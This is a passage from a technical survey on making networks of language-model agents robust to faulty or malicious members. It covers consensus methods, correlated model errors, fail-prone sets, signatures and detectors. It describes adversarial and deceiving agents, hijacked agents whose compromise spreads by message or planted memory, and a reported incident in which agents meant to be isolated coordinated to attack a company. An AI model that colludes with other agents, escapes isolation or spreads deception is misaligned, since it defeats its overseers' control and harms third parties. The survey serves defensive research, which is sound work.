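Lee and colleagues ran this attack with the group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary from the first section. The agents answered commonsense questions in a complete network, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one. Their average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% with CP-WBFT but ended at 69.5% with Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus. These averages include the adversary, which was almost always wrong, so they could not have exceeded 85.7%. The honest agents alone ended at about 17% with CP-WBFT and 81% with Self-Anchored Consensus.

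In Self-Anchored Consensus, no agent relies on another's stated confidence. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round it then does the following:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, using its own model. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently and then judge the answer.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
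4. It rewrites its answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

Suppose F = 3, an agent scores its own answer 0.8, and its neighbours' answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four of these are below 0.8, so the agent drops the lowest three and reads the other three. Seven agents running six rounds need 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

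Self-Anchored Consensus can work on a less robust network than W-MSR, the averaging rule that drops extreme values, because it drops answers at one end only. W-MSR can discard up to 2F neighbours in a round, since a harmful number may be too high or too low. Self-Anchored Consensus discards at most F, because a high score is never a reason to distrust an answer. After those F are discarded, an (F + 1)-robust network is still connected enough for at least one agent's information to reach all the others. W-MSR's guarantee requires (2F + 1)-robustness when each honest agent has at most F bad neighbours. A complete network of seven agents is 4-robust, which allows F = 3 with Self-Anchored Consensus but only F = 1 with W-MSR.

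The guarantee is also weaker than W-MSR's, whose condition ensures that the honest agents' numbers converge. Lee and colleagues prove that information can still spread after filtering, and that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable one. They don't prove that the agents will agree or be right. They state the claim about scores for all agents, but it fails for some faulty ones. A faulty agent that scores its own answer 0.2 keeps a bad answer that scores 0.3, even when every reliable answer scores 0.9.

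The filter depends on how well each receiver scores answers. It removes only low-scoring answers, so a wrong answer that is persuasive enough to score high gets through. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. Their experiments tested neither weakness, because the adversary sent every agent an answer that a weak model had produced for a different question, which even a poor scorer can usually reject. The same adversary was much more dangerous to CP-WBFT, because its false confidence directly affected the decision.

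The table shows how accurate the strong agents were before and after they exchanged answers on a complete network. MATH, AIME and HMMT are sets of mathematics problems.

| Questions | Number | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 30 | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH, sample | 100 | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
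| AIME 2025 | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Thirty questions are too few to measure small differences. If an agent gets 25 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. But the collapse of CP-WBFT is much too large to be due to chance, and it occurs in all five tests.

It is less clear whether communicating helped the agents. On MATH-500, the largest test, the strong agents improved by four points and the weak ones rose from 42% to 55%. On the other four tests, the strong agents ended slightly worse than they began.

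The HMMT test is the only one with a recent frontier model, and it has four strong agents, three adversaries and no weak agents. All four strong agents answered every question correctly before they communicated with other agents. A majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four votes to three. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the strong agents were right on 93% of the questions. The method prevented most of the damage from the three adversaries, but the strong agents would have done better without reading the adversaries' answers.

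Debate among honest agents doesn't help much either. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared a debate among three agents with a vote on their first answers. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point with two of the three models tested, and the result for the third was inconclusive. Debate also made the agents more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

### Leaving the scoring to separate agents

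Another design has a separate group of agents score the answers. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, developed it as an alternative to procedures in which one agent, the leader, proposes an answer and the others vote on it. In those procedures, each bad leader wastes a round. A mediocre answer can also win, because agents whose own answers are worse will vote for it.

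In the DecentLLMs system, worker agents answer the question at the same time without consulting each other. Evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic holds. They share their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents an evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients. The language models are used only to write and score answers. Each evaluator then runs code that combines the scores for each answer using the geometric median and selects the answer with the highest combined score. The honest evaluators choose the same answer because they all apply the same formula to the same scores.

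On 100 exam questions, the system chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two kinds of vote on a leader's proposal, but they didn't run those procedures. They assumed that the vote would settle on an answer about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking and counted how often that answer was right. The comparison shows that the ranking carries information about which answers are right, but it is little evidence of how real procedures with leaders perform. Most of the evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also much stronger models than the workers and might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

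Jo and Park tested resilience on a single question. To eight honest evaluators, they added bad ones that gave a bad worker's answer 100 points and all other answers 0. The system chose an honest worker's answer with up to six bad evaluators and the bad worker's answer with seven. The median failed even though seven out of fifteen is still a minority.

The likely reason is that the honest evaluators disagreed. The seven bad evaluators all gave exactly the same scores, and the geometric median stays at those scores unless the honest evaluators pull it away with a combined force of more than seven. Each honest evaluator pulls with a force of one towards its own scores, so eight can move the median if they all pull in the same direction, but may not if their directions differ. Adding up each evaluator's points for an answer and then taking the ordinary median of the totals might fix this. With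 seven bad evaluators, the published scores give a median of 66 for each of the two best honest answers, both of which were correct, and 39 for the bad worker's answer.

The honest evaluators disagreed widely. GPT-4o gave one wrong answer 94 points out of 100, while a large Qwen3 model gave it 17. Another wrong answer ranked fourth of ten, ahead of two correct ones. The bad worker was easy to spot in comparison, because it inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A worker that lied more carefully could easily have stayed within the range of the honest evaluators' opinions.

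### When no agent can check the answer alone

Receivers can score a mathematics answer because each of them has the whole problem, but in many tasks each agent has only part of the evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tests this with stories in which agents hold different testimony, so none can find out what happened until the others share what they know. Most agents voted for the truth in 72.5% of 360 runs without a deceiver, but in only 14.2% of runs with one, not counting the deceiver's own vote.

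*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 agents in discussions of news articles. Each honest agent received true but partial evidence about an article, and one malicious agent received misinformation about the same article. GPT-4.1 could identify every false item when it had the full article. In the discussions, however, 58.9% of the final outputs contained misinformation, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions.

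The honest agents also lost much of the evidence that could have exposed the lie. After three rounds, they had kept 19.3% of the critical facts with a malicious agent present, compared with 46.5% without one. Self-Anchored Consensus relies on agents solving the problem independently before they score an answer, but an agent in this position can't do that. It has to judge claims by how plausible they sound or by how many others support them, and if it counts supporters, the number of bad agents matters again.

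## What happens to the limits when agents fail together?

The limits in the earlier sections hold for any f bad agents, but a designer still has to choose f by estimating how many could be bad at once.

Suppose a network of ten agents can tolerate three bad ones, and each agent has a 5% chance of being bad in a given run. If they fail independently, four or more are bad about once in a thousand runs. If they instead share one flaw that appears in 5% of runs, all ten are bad in those runs, and the network exceeds its limit about fifty times as often. Testing one agent at a time would give the same 5% rate in both cases.

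| How the ten agents fail | At least one is bad | Four or more are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 0.1% |
| A tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared flaw | 37% | 0.6% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, a shared flaw appears in only one run in 200 but accounts for most of the runs that break the limit. Adding agents doesn't reduce the risk from a shared flaw. Going from four agents that tolerate one bad one to ten that tolerate three cuts the risk from 1.4% to 0.1% if failures are independent, but if all the agents share the flaw, the risk is 5% however many there are.

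When agents fail together, a network that can't tolerate any bad agents does better, as the second column shows, but a network that relies on working agents to make up for failed ones does worse.

Some shared failures don't count towards f. If ten agents all misread a question in the same way, they are still honest because they follow the procedure, and the limits give no protection against their shared error. But if a hidden instruction hijacks every copy of a model, the copies stop following the procedure, so they all count towards f.

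### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The easiest way to get ten language-model agents is to run ten copies of one model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how independent such copies are. Models read the opening of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred which of two conventions each player used for hints. Three copies judged each player. The table covers players whose convention the models had some evidence about.

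| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The stronger model made far fewer mistakes, but its copies shared most of the remaining ones. At maximum reasoning effort, it used 13 times as many tokens (units of text) but was no more accurate on these players.

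Teams drawn from four different Claude models did slightly better, with all three members wrong 7.5% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater attribute most of the shared error to some players being harder to read than others, which mixing models can't change.

Votes from copies lose value in a similar way. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth

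$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Its measured correlations for samples from one model range from 0.53 to 0.97. At 0.53, ten votes are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a million are worth less than 1.9.

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for company and architecture.

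The link between similar errors and a shared company or family may not hold for every task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimating quantities tended to err in the same direction on the same items, but pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other pairs.

Shared mistakes weaken two of the defences described for language-model agents: voting and having agents score each other's answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right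 when it makes the same mistake.

These figures don't show how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%, with a plausible range of 3% to 8%). A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model, so the true rate may be lower.

Chen had estimated this rate from the correlations between pairs of models and got only about 2%. But pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time. In one network, either exactly one agent is wrong or all three are. In another, either none is wrong or exactly two are. Each network has four possible patterns, all equally likely. Any two agents fail independently in both networks, but all three are wrong a quarter of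 the time in the first and never in the second. A designer who wants to justify f therefore has to measure failures of whole groups.

Mixing models can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately and their versions often failed on the same inputs. This time coding agents wrote the programs, using various models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed an entry test ran on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version had to follow.

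All of this evidence concerns mistakes rather than deliberate attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a mixed group of models is still exposed to poisoned text in shared training data and to attacks that carry over from one model to another.

### Listing which agents may fail together

If a designer knows what the agents have in common, they can replace the single number f with a list of groups that may fail together, called fail-prone sets. Some or all of a set's members may be bad in the same run, but the design doesn't cover a combination of bad agents that no single set contains. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) notes that Hirt and Maurer independently introduced the same idea under the name "adversary structures".

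Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry all the way down*, give the condition that replaces the one-third limit. If P is the whole network, then for any three fail-prone sets

$$F_1\cup F_2\cup F_3 \neq P$$

No three sets on the list may together include every agent in the network. If every group of f agents is on the list, three groups can include up to 3f agents, so the condition becomes n > 3f.

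An agent can't wait for messages from everyone, because all the members of one fail-prone set may stay silent. Suppose one agent proceeds without hearing from F₁ and another without hearing from F₂. The only agents both have heard from are those outside F₁ and F₂. If a third fail-prone set F₃ contained all of these, they could all lie and lead the two agents to different decisions, which is why three sets matter.

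If a network has nine agents, three on each of the base models A, B and C, and must survive the failure of any one model, it has three fail-prone sets of three agents each. Together these sets cover all nine agents, so no procedure can guarantee exact agreement. Ninety agents on the same three models would do no better, because agents on the same model fail together and so count as one, and three agents can't guarantee exact agreement if one of them may lie.

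Adding a fourth model solves the problem. If one B agent and one C agent switch to model D, the groups have three, two, two and two members, and no three groups include every agent. The network can then survive the failure of all three A agents, although nine agents can tolerate only two bad ones when the bad agents could be any of the nine. A network of ten agents, with seven on model A and one each on B, C and D, could survive the failure of all seven A agents.

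With seven agents on model A, this extra tolerance means the guarantee no longer covers one bad A agent together with one bad B agent, because no set on the list contains both. A ten-agent system designed to tolerate any three bad agents would handle that pair.

Agents can share a hosting company as well as a base model. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) describes an example by Cachin in which computers differ in both operating system and location. The same idea works for sixteen agents, one for each combination of four base models and four hosting companies. If one model and one host can fail at the same time, up to seven agents can be bad. Any three such failures remove at most three models and three hosts, so at least one agent is always left and the condition holds. A limit based only on the number of bad agents would allow just five out of sixteen.

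In *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, Senn and Cachin (2025) let each agent choose which of these attributes it thinks best predicts future failures. They require each attribute to take at least four values, for the same reason that three models weren't enough above. But Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that separate lists don't make consensus possible in more situations, since a suitable common list can tolerate every failure under which agents with separate lists could still reach consensus.

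A list of fail-prone sets can only be as accurate as the designer's knowledge of what the agents share. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A designer who grouped agents by company would have put these models in different sets. If no available model can solve a problem, the only accurate fail-prone set is the whole network, and the agents need some check from outside it.

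### Faults that spread by message

In the cases discussed so far, one agent's failure hasn't caused another's. But language-model agents act on the text they read, so a bad agent may be able to turn its neighbours bad. An agent that turns bad halfway through a run counts towards f just like one that was bad from the start, so the designer has to allow for every agent that could turn bad before the run ends, not just those that are bad at the start.

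Suppose one of ten agents is bad, and each bad agent converts one honest agent per round. After two rounds there are four bad agents, too many for a network designed to tolerate three. The procedure for exact agreement with f = 3 needs four rounds, so the network exceeds its limit before the procedure finishes. A network of a hundred agents can tolerate 33 bad ones, but the procedure then needs 34 rounds. If that network also starts with one bad agent, it has 64 after six rounds.

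Repairs can slow this down. In a simple model of a large network, each bad agent contacts β randomly chosen agents per round and converts those that are honest, while a fraction γ of the bad agents recover. If x is the bad share of the network, it changes per round by about

$$\beta x(1-x)-\gamma x$$

The share of bad agents settles near 1 − γ/β if the repair rate γ is smaller than the infection rate β, and near zero otherwise. To keep the share below a third, the repair rate must be more than two thirds of the infection rate. With β = 0.3, repairing 10% of bad agents per round leaves two thirds of the network bad, and repairing 25% leaves a sixth. This model assumes that agents can catch the fault again after recovering and that someone can tell which agents to repair.

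*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) measured one way that failure spreads between agents. In its news discussions, more than a third of the honest agents repeated misinformation when one malicious agent was present. Those agents still counted as honest, but a neighbour is no better off receiving a false claim from them than from a liar.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers work up to April 2026, Chu (2026) warns that one compromised agent can compromise a whole network through the trust agents place in each other. Memory can make such a fault last. Chu cites an attack that planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success rate. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little basis for estimating β or γ in a real system.

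An incident in July 2026 shows how large the bad share can become. The *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. That is 58% of the agents on the board, which exceeds both the one-third and one-half limits. It is a much smaller share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, so whether the bad agents were a minority depends on which agents count as the network. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that the main model involved was a single internal one, and that a second model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Assuming a bad minority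 would have been wrong for the group on the board, but a designer who listed fail-prone sets by base model would have put most of these agents in one set.

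## How far does the limit rise when misbehaviour leaves proof?

Fail-prone sets let a network tolerate more bad agents by limiting which ones can be bad together. Limiting what a bad agent can hide has a similar effect. The one-third limit on exact agreement assumes that every bad agent can tell different agents different things and deny it afterwards, but many faults are easier to notice.

Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, distinguish three kinds of fault by what the other agents receive:

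- An evident fault is obvious to every honest agent. For example, the bad agent sends nothing, or sends a message that fails a format check.
- A consistent fault is a plausible but wrong message that is the same for everyone, such as a thermometer broadcasting 30 degrees in a room at 20.
- An equivocating fault gives different agents different messages.

An agent counts as an equivocator whatever the cause of the inconsistency. For example, an agent that crashes halfway through sending its messages counts, because some agents have its value and others have nothing.

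Treating every fault as equivocation means that some agents add no fault tolerance. Without signatures, networks of four, five and six agents all tolerate only one bad agent, so the fifth and sixth just make failure more likely. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance of two or more bad agents is 1.4% with four agents and 3.3% with six. But if the faults are crashes, six agents can survive more of them than four can.

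### Counting the three kinds separately

In 1988, Thambidurai and Park proposed a procedure for a network with at most a equivocating agents, s consistent liars and b evident failures. It requires

$$n > 2a + 2s + b + r, \qquad r \ge a$$

where r is the number of rounds in which agents relay what they heard, after a first round in which the sender sends its value.

The weights come from counting votes. Suppose the sender is honest and there is one round of relaying. Each receiver discards the evident errors and takes the majority of the remaining reports. An evident failure removes one correct report. A liar also adds a wrong report, which another honest agent must cancel. Each relay round requires one more agent, because the agent whose message is being relayed doesn't take part. Each equivocator requires its own relay round, so the network needs three more agents for each one.

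| Bad agents among ten | Relay rounds | 2a + 2s + b + r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 equivocators | 3 | 9 |
| 4 consistent liars | 1 | 9 |
| 8 evident failures | 1 | 9 |
| 1 equivocator, 2 consistent liars, 2 evident failures | 1 | 9 |

In the last row, half the network is bad. But the designer has to fix the number of relay rounds, r, in advance, so one design can't cover every row. A ten-agent network that relays for three rounds to survive three equivocators has no guarantee against four consistent liars, since 8 + 3 = 11, which is more than ten. Lincoln and Rushby note that extra rounds are counterproductive when all the liars are consistent. The bound also underestimates how many evident failures a network can survive. Lincoln and Rushby prove that if every fault is evident, any number of agents may fail as long as the network has more agents than relay rounds, so ten agents could survive nine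 failures.

The bound was correct, but Lincoln and Rushby found a flaw in the procedure when they tried to check its proof by computer. The procedure fails with five agents when the sender has crashed and one of the four receivers is a liar. The three honest receivers each report an error. Under the procedure, they discard errors before voting, so the only value left is the liar's, and the liar can send each of them a different one. More honest receivers wouldn't help, because they would all report errors too.

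The corrected procedure still discards missing messages, but it counts a report of a missing message as a vote. The honest receivers then have three matching reports against one lie, so they agree that the sender has failed. Lincoln and Rushby admit they wrote convincing proofs of other repairs that also turned out to be wrong, a good reason to distrust informal arguments about mixed faults.

Their analysis also reduces the number of agents needed to tolerate a broken link from three to two. If a link garbles what an honest receiver hears, that receiver passes the same wrong value to everyone, so the designer can count the receiver as a consistent liar. However, the guarantee then no longer covers that receiver's own decision.

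On a complete network, the bad language-model agents in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues and by Anand and Pappas count as consistent liars, so the relevant limit was one half.

### What signatures add

A digital signature is a number that an agent computes from a message and a private key. Anyone can check it with the agent's public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. A lying agent can still sign false statements of its own, but it can't misreport what another agent said.

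Signatures resolve the case that three agents couldn't solve. A heard "attack" from S, but B told A that S had ordered a retreat, and A couldn't tell which of them was lying. Now B has to show A a retreat order signed by S. No such order exists if S is honest, so if B produces one, S has signed two conflicting orders and must be the liar.

A dishonest sender can still exploit the deadline. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes a sender that stays silent in the first of two rounds and, in the second, sends a signed order to only some of the receivers. Those receivers obey it, the others fall back on the default, and they have no time left to compare what they received.

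A procedure that Dolev and Strong published in 1983 prevents this by demanding more signatures as time passes:

1. In round 1, the sender signs its order and sends it to everyone.
2. In round k, an agent accepts an order only if it carries the signatures of k different agents, starting with the sender's.
3. An agent that accepts a new order before the last round adds its own signature and sends the order to everyone. It does this for at most two orders, since two are enough to expose the sender.
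4. After f + 1 rounds, an agent that has accepted exactly one order follows it. Any other agent uses the default.

If an honest agent accepts an order before the last round, every other honest agent receives it in the next round with enough signatures. An order that an honest agent accepts in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest agent that has already sent the order to everyone. The honest agents therefore either all follow the same order or all use the default.

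This works for any f below n. In a network of ten agents with eight liars, the two honest agents still agree after nine rounds. Even with signatures, a deterministic procedure still needs f + 1 rounds in the worst case. Random choices can reduce the average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* presents a procedure that takes ten rounds on average, however large the network, if most agents are honest and the attacker chooses at the start which agents to corrupt.

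Agreeing on a value that reflects the agents' own inputs is harder than passing on one sender's order. If ten agents each broadcast a signed temperature reading, the honest ones will all end up with the same list. But if five readings are 20, five are 30 and up to five agents may be bad, the agents can't tell which readings are honest, just as a server can't when half its workers are bad. This kind of agreement therefore requires an honest majority, n ≥ 2f + 1.

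People outside the network also need an honest majority. An agent that accepts an order with three signatures in round 3 would have to reject the same order in round 4, and it can't prove afterwards when the order arrived. Decentralized Thoughts points out that if half or more of the agents are bad, the procedure therefore fails for outside clients who aren't online throughout. A user who asks ten agents what they decided can only go by what most of them report.

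### When messages can be late

The rule about signatures and rounds depends on messages arriving on time. Dwork and colleagues show that exact agreement under partial synchrony needs n ≥ 3f + 1, with or without signatures.

Suppose a procedure let ten agents tolerate four liars. Of the six honest agents, three (group P) start with "attack" and three (group Q) start with "retreat". Messages between P and Q are delayed. The four liars act towards P as if they had started with "attack", and towards Q as if they had started with "retreat".

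P can't wait for Q, because the three agents in Q might be bad and permanently silent. In that case, every honest agent could have started with "attack", so P has to attack. Q has to retreat for the same reason.

The liars signed contradictory statements with their own keys, without forging anything. P and Q will have proof of this once their messages get through, but by then they will already have made conflicting decisions.

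Late messages make even crashes harder to tolerate. For ten agents to survive any five crashes, each half must be able to decide without the other. If messages between the halves are late, one half may decide on 0 and the other on 1. Tolerating f crashes therefore takes at least 2f + 1 agents.

To tolerate more liars, a network has to stop them from contradicting themselves. One way is to give each agent a small trusted component that holds its signing key and a counter. The component stamps each outgoing message with the next number and never uses a number twice. If a liar sends P "attack" as message 7, it can't send Q "retreat" as message 7. It could send Q "retreat" as message 8, but Q would notice that message 7 is missing and wait for it. An attested log has the same effect, because the component records messages in a numbered list that the agent can't rewrite.

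In the section on exact agreement, any two groups large enough to support a decision had to share an honest agent. If no agent can equivocate, sharing any agent is enough, because even a liar can't support two values. For example, ten agents with four liars can use groups of six, which always overlap. The requirement falls from n ≥ 3f + 1 to n ≥ 2f + 1.

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) builds on this limit. Each computer in its system has a protected part that can only crash and an exposed part that an attacker may control completely. A separate chip, a security kernel or a virtualisation layer can keep the two apart. If up to k computers may be offline for repair at once, the system needs k more computers, so n ≥ 2f + 1 + k.

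The extra tolerance depends entirely on the trusted hardware, and agents that use the same chip share its flaws. Two groups of six out of ten may have only two agents in common, so if an attacker breaks the hardware, two liars may be enough to cause a conflict. Groups of seven would have withstood three liars without any trusted hardware.

Language-model agents may not need special hardware. The model writes the text, but ordinary code around it sends the messages. If a hidden instruction hijacks the model but not the code, the code can still number each message and send the same one to everyone, so the hijacked agent can't equivocate. This fails if the agent can change its own code or reach the others through another channel.

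Agents can also prevent equivocation by endorsing each other's messages. *Interactive Consistency in practical, mostly-asynchronous systems* (Diamantopoulos, Maneas and colleagues, 2014) uses this method to collect every agent's value. A sender must obtain signed endorsements from n − f agents before anyone accepts its value, and an honest agent endorses only the first value it receives from that sender. With ten agents and three liars, two different values would need seven endorsements each, so at least four agents would have to endorse both, but only the three liars would do so. With four liars the method fails, because two sets of six endorsements may overlap only in liars. The method therefore stops equivocation within the one-third limit but doesn't raise the limit.

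The table gives the smallest network that can guarantee exact agreement on the agents' own inputs, and the number of bad agents that ten agents can tolerate.

| What bad agents can do | Synchronous | Out of ten | Partially synchronous | Out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | f + 1 | 9 | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Anything except equivocate, because of trusted components | 2f + 1 | 4 | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Anything except forge signatures | 2f + 1 | 4 | 3f + 1 | 3 |
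| Anything | 3f + 1 | 3 | 3f + 1 | 3 |

For a broadcast from one sender in a synchronous network, signatures reduce the required number of agents to f + 1. In a fully asynchronous network, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in any of these rows if even one agent may fail.

### Exposing the liars afterwards

The table assumes that a network must avoid conflicting decisions and also finish. A designer can trade one against the other. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, state the limit for partially synchronous networks. A procedure can prevent conflicts when less than a share α of the agents is bad, and keep making decisions when less than a share β is bad, only if

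$$\alpha + 2\beta \le 1$$

Suppose ten agents finalise a decision when enough of them have signed it. If they need seven signatures, three liars can't cause a conflict and three silent agents can't block a decision. If they need nine, it takes eight liars to cause a conflict, but two silent agents can block any decision. The stricter rule suits a network where a wrong action would be much worse than a delay.

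When a conflict happens, the signatures show who caused it. If two conflicting decisions each have seven signatures from the same group of ten agents, at least four agents signed both. Real procedures let agents change their votes under certain conditions, which complicates the evidence, but the same idea applies. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call a procedure accountable if any conflict produces proof of guilt against enough agents, which means at least a third of the network for procedures with the usual one-third limit.

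Proof of guilt is a set of messages that could not exist if the agent had followed the procedure, so no honest agent can be proved guilty. But a bad agent that only withholds its votes leaves no proof, because it looks like an honest agent with a slow connection, and it can help block decisions indefinitely. Most of the failed runs in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues were timeouts, which leave no such proof.

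The agents can use proof of guilt to recover from a conflict. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden describe a recovery procedure for agents that maintain a shared log of decisions. It can be added to any accountable procedure, and works as follows:

1. Honest agents forward the messages they receive, so that they all soon learn of any conflict. They then stop and sign a statement of the log as they had it.
2. A leader proposes which provably guilty agents to remove and which log to restart from. It attaches the signed statements to justify the choice of log.
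3. The agents it hasn't proposed to remove check the evidence and vote. If the leader is dishonest and the vote fails, another leader tries.
4. The remaining agents restart the original procedure from the chosen log.

Voting is necessary because the agents may hold different evidence. Proof against thirty agents may exist in the network without every honest agent having seen it, but the honest agents must all remove the same agents.

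Suppose 90 agents use a procedure with the one-third limit. Causing a conflict takes at least 30 bad agents, and each conflict exposes at least a third of the agents still in the network.

| Bad agents at the start | Bad agents after one removal | Bad agents after two removals | Most conflicts they can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 29 | | | 0 |
| 30 to 49 | At most 19 of 60 | | 1 |
| 50 to 59 | At most 29 of 60 | At most 9 of 40 | 2 |
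| 60 or more | 30 or more of 60 possible | | No guarantee |

The boundaries at 50 and 60 are 5/9 and 2/3 of the network. Recovery fails with 60 or more bad agents because honest agents may no longer be a majority of those who vote on whom to remove. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no procedure can improve on these shares if it must also keep working when up to a third of its agents are bad.

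Recovery also needs a limit on message delays while it is happening, called Δ\*. This limit can be much longer than the usual delay, and the network can still make everyday decisions at its usual speed, but a decision is safe from reversal only after it has stood for 2Δ\*. If Δ\* is one hour, an agent should wait two hours before doing anything it can't undo, and each leader's attempt at recovery takes eight hours. The possible leaders include the agents about to be removed, so only a little over a third of them may be honest. Because their order is random, it takes fewer than three attempts on average to reach an honest leader. Without such a limit on delays, no procedure can bound how far back it might have to reverse decisions.

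A group training a model could reverse decisions by returning to an earlier copy of the parameters. But agents that have sent emails or moved money can't reverse those actions by editing a log. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed the procedure for systems such as cryptocurrencies, where participants may not accept any outside authority. A company running its own agents could pause them and let an administrator read the evidence, so it wouldn't need an honest majority among the remaining agents.

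### Signed messages from learning agents

All of these methods expose an agent by comparing its messages with each other or with the voting rules. A learning agent can do harm while passing both checks. If a worker trains on poisoned data and sends the same signed gradient to everyone, the signature proves who sent the gradient but not that the training data was clean. A hijacked language-model agent still has its signing key, so its signature on a harmful message doesn't identify who planted the instruction.

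More detailed logs could provide more proof. Suppose each worker signs a record of its data, random choices and every message it receives. Another agent could then repeat the calculation, and a mismatch would show that the worker had departed from the procedure. In Gao and colleagues' method, neighbours do this for simple averages.

Repeating a training step to check it takes as much computation as the original step. It also requires the worker's data, and workers often train separately because they can't share their data. The results may differ slightly on different hardware, so the check needs a tolerance, and a bad worker can hide small errors within it. Even a perfect match shows only that the worker processed the recorded data correctly, and the data themselves may still be bad.

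Signatures can still help agents that train without a server. In a synchronous network, they can ensure that all honest agents work from the same gradients, so averaging agreement needs only n ≥ 2f + 1. But signatures don't show whether an outlying gradient comes from an attacker or an honest worker with unusual data, so they don't reduce the unavoidable error described in the section on joint training.

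## Does an imperfect detector raise the limit?

Signatures can prove that an agent contradicted itself, but most harmful behaviour gives only grounds for suspicion. A detector that relies on suspicion will miss some bad agents and flag some honest ones, but it can still help a great deal.

Suppose 40 of 100 agents are bad, seven more than the network can tolerate. A detector catches 95% of the bad agents and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so on average it flags 38 bad agents and 3 honest ones. If the network excludes every flagged agent, 59 agents remain, two of them bad, and a network of that size can tolerate 19 bad agents.

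A much weaker detector would also do. Let δ be the bad share of the network, m the share of bad agents that the detector misses, and a the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags. The remaining network is within the one-third limit if

$$\delta m < \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\delta)(1-a)$$

With a = 5%, the detector has to catch about 30% of the bad agents when δ = 0.4 and about 95% when δ = 0.9. Flagging agents at random never helps, because it removes the same share of good and bad agents.

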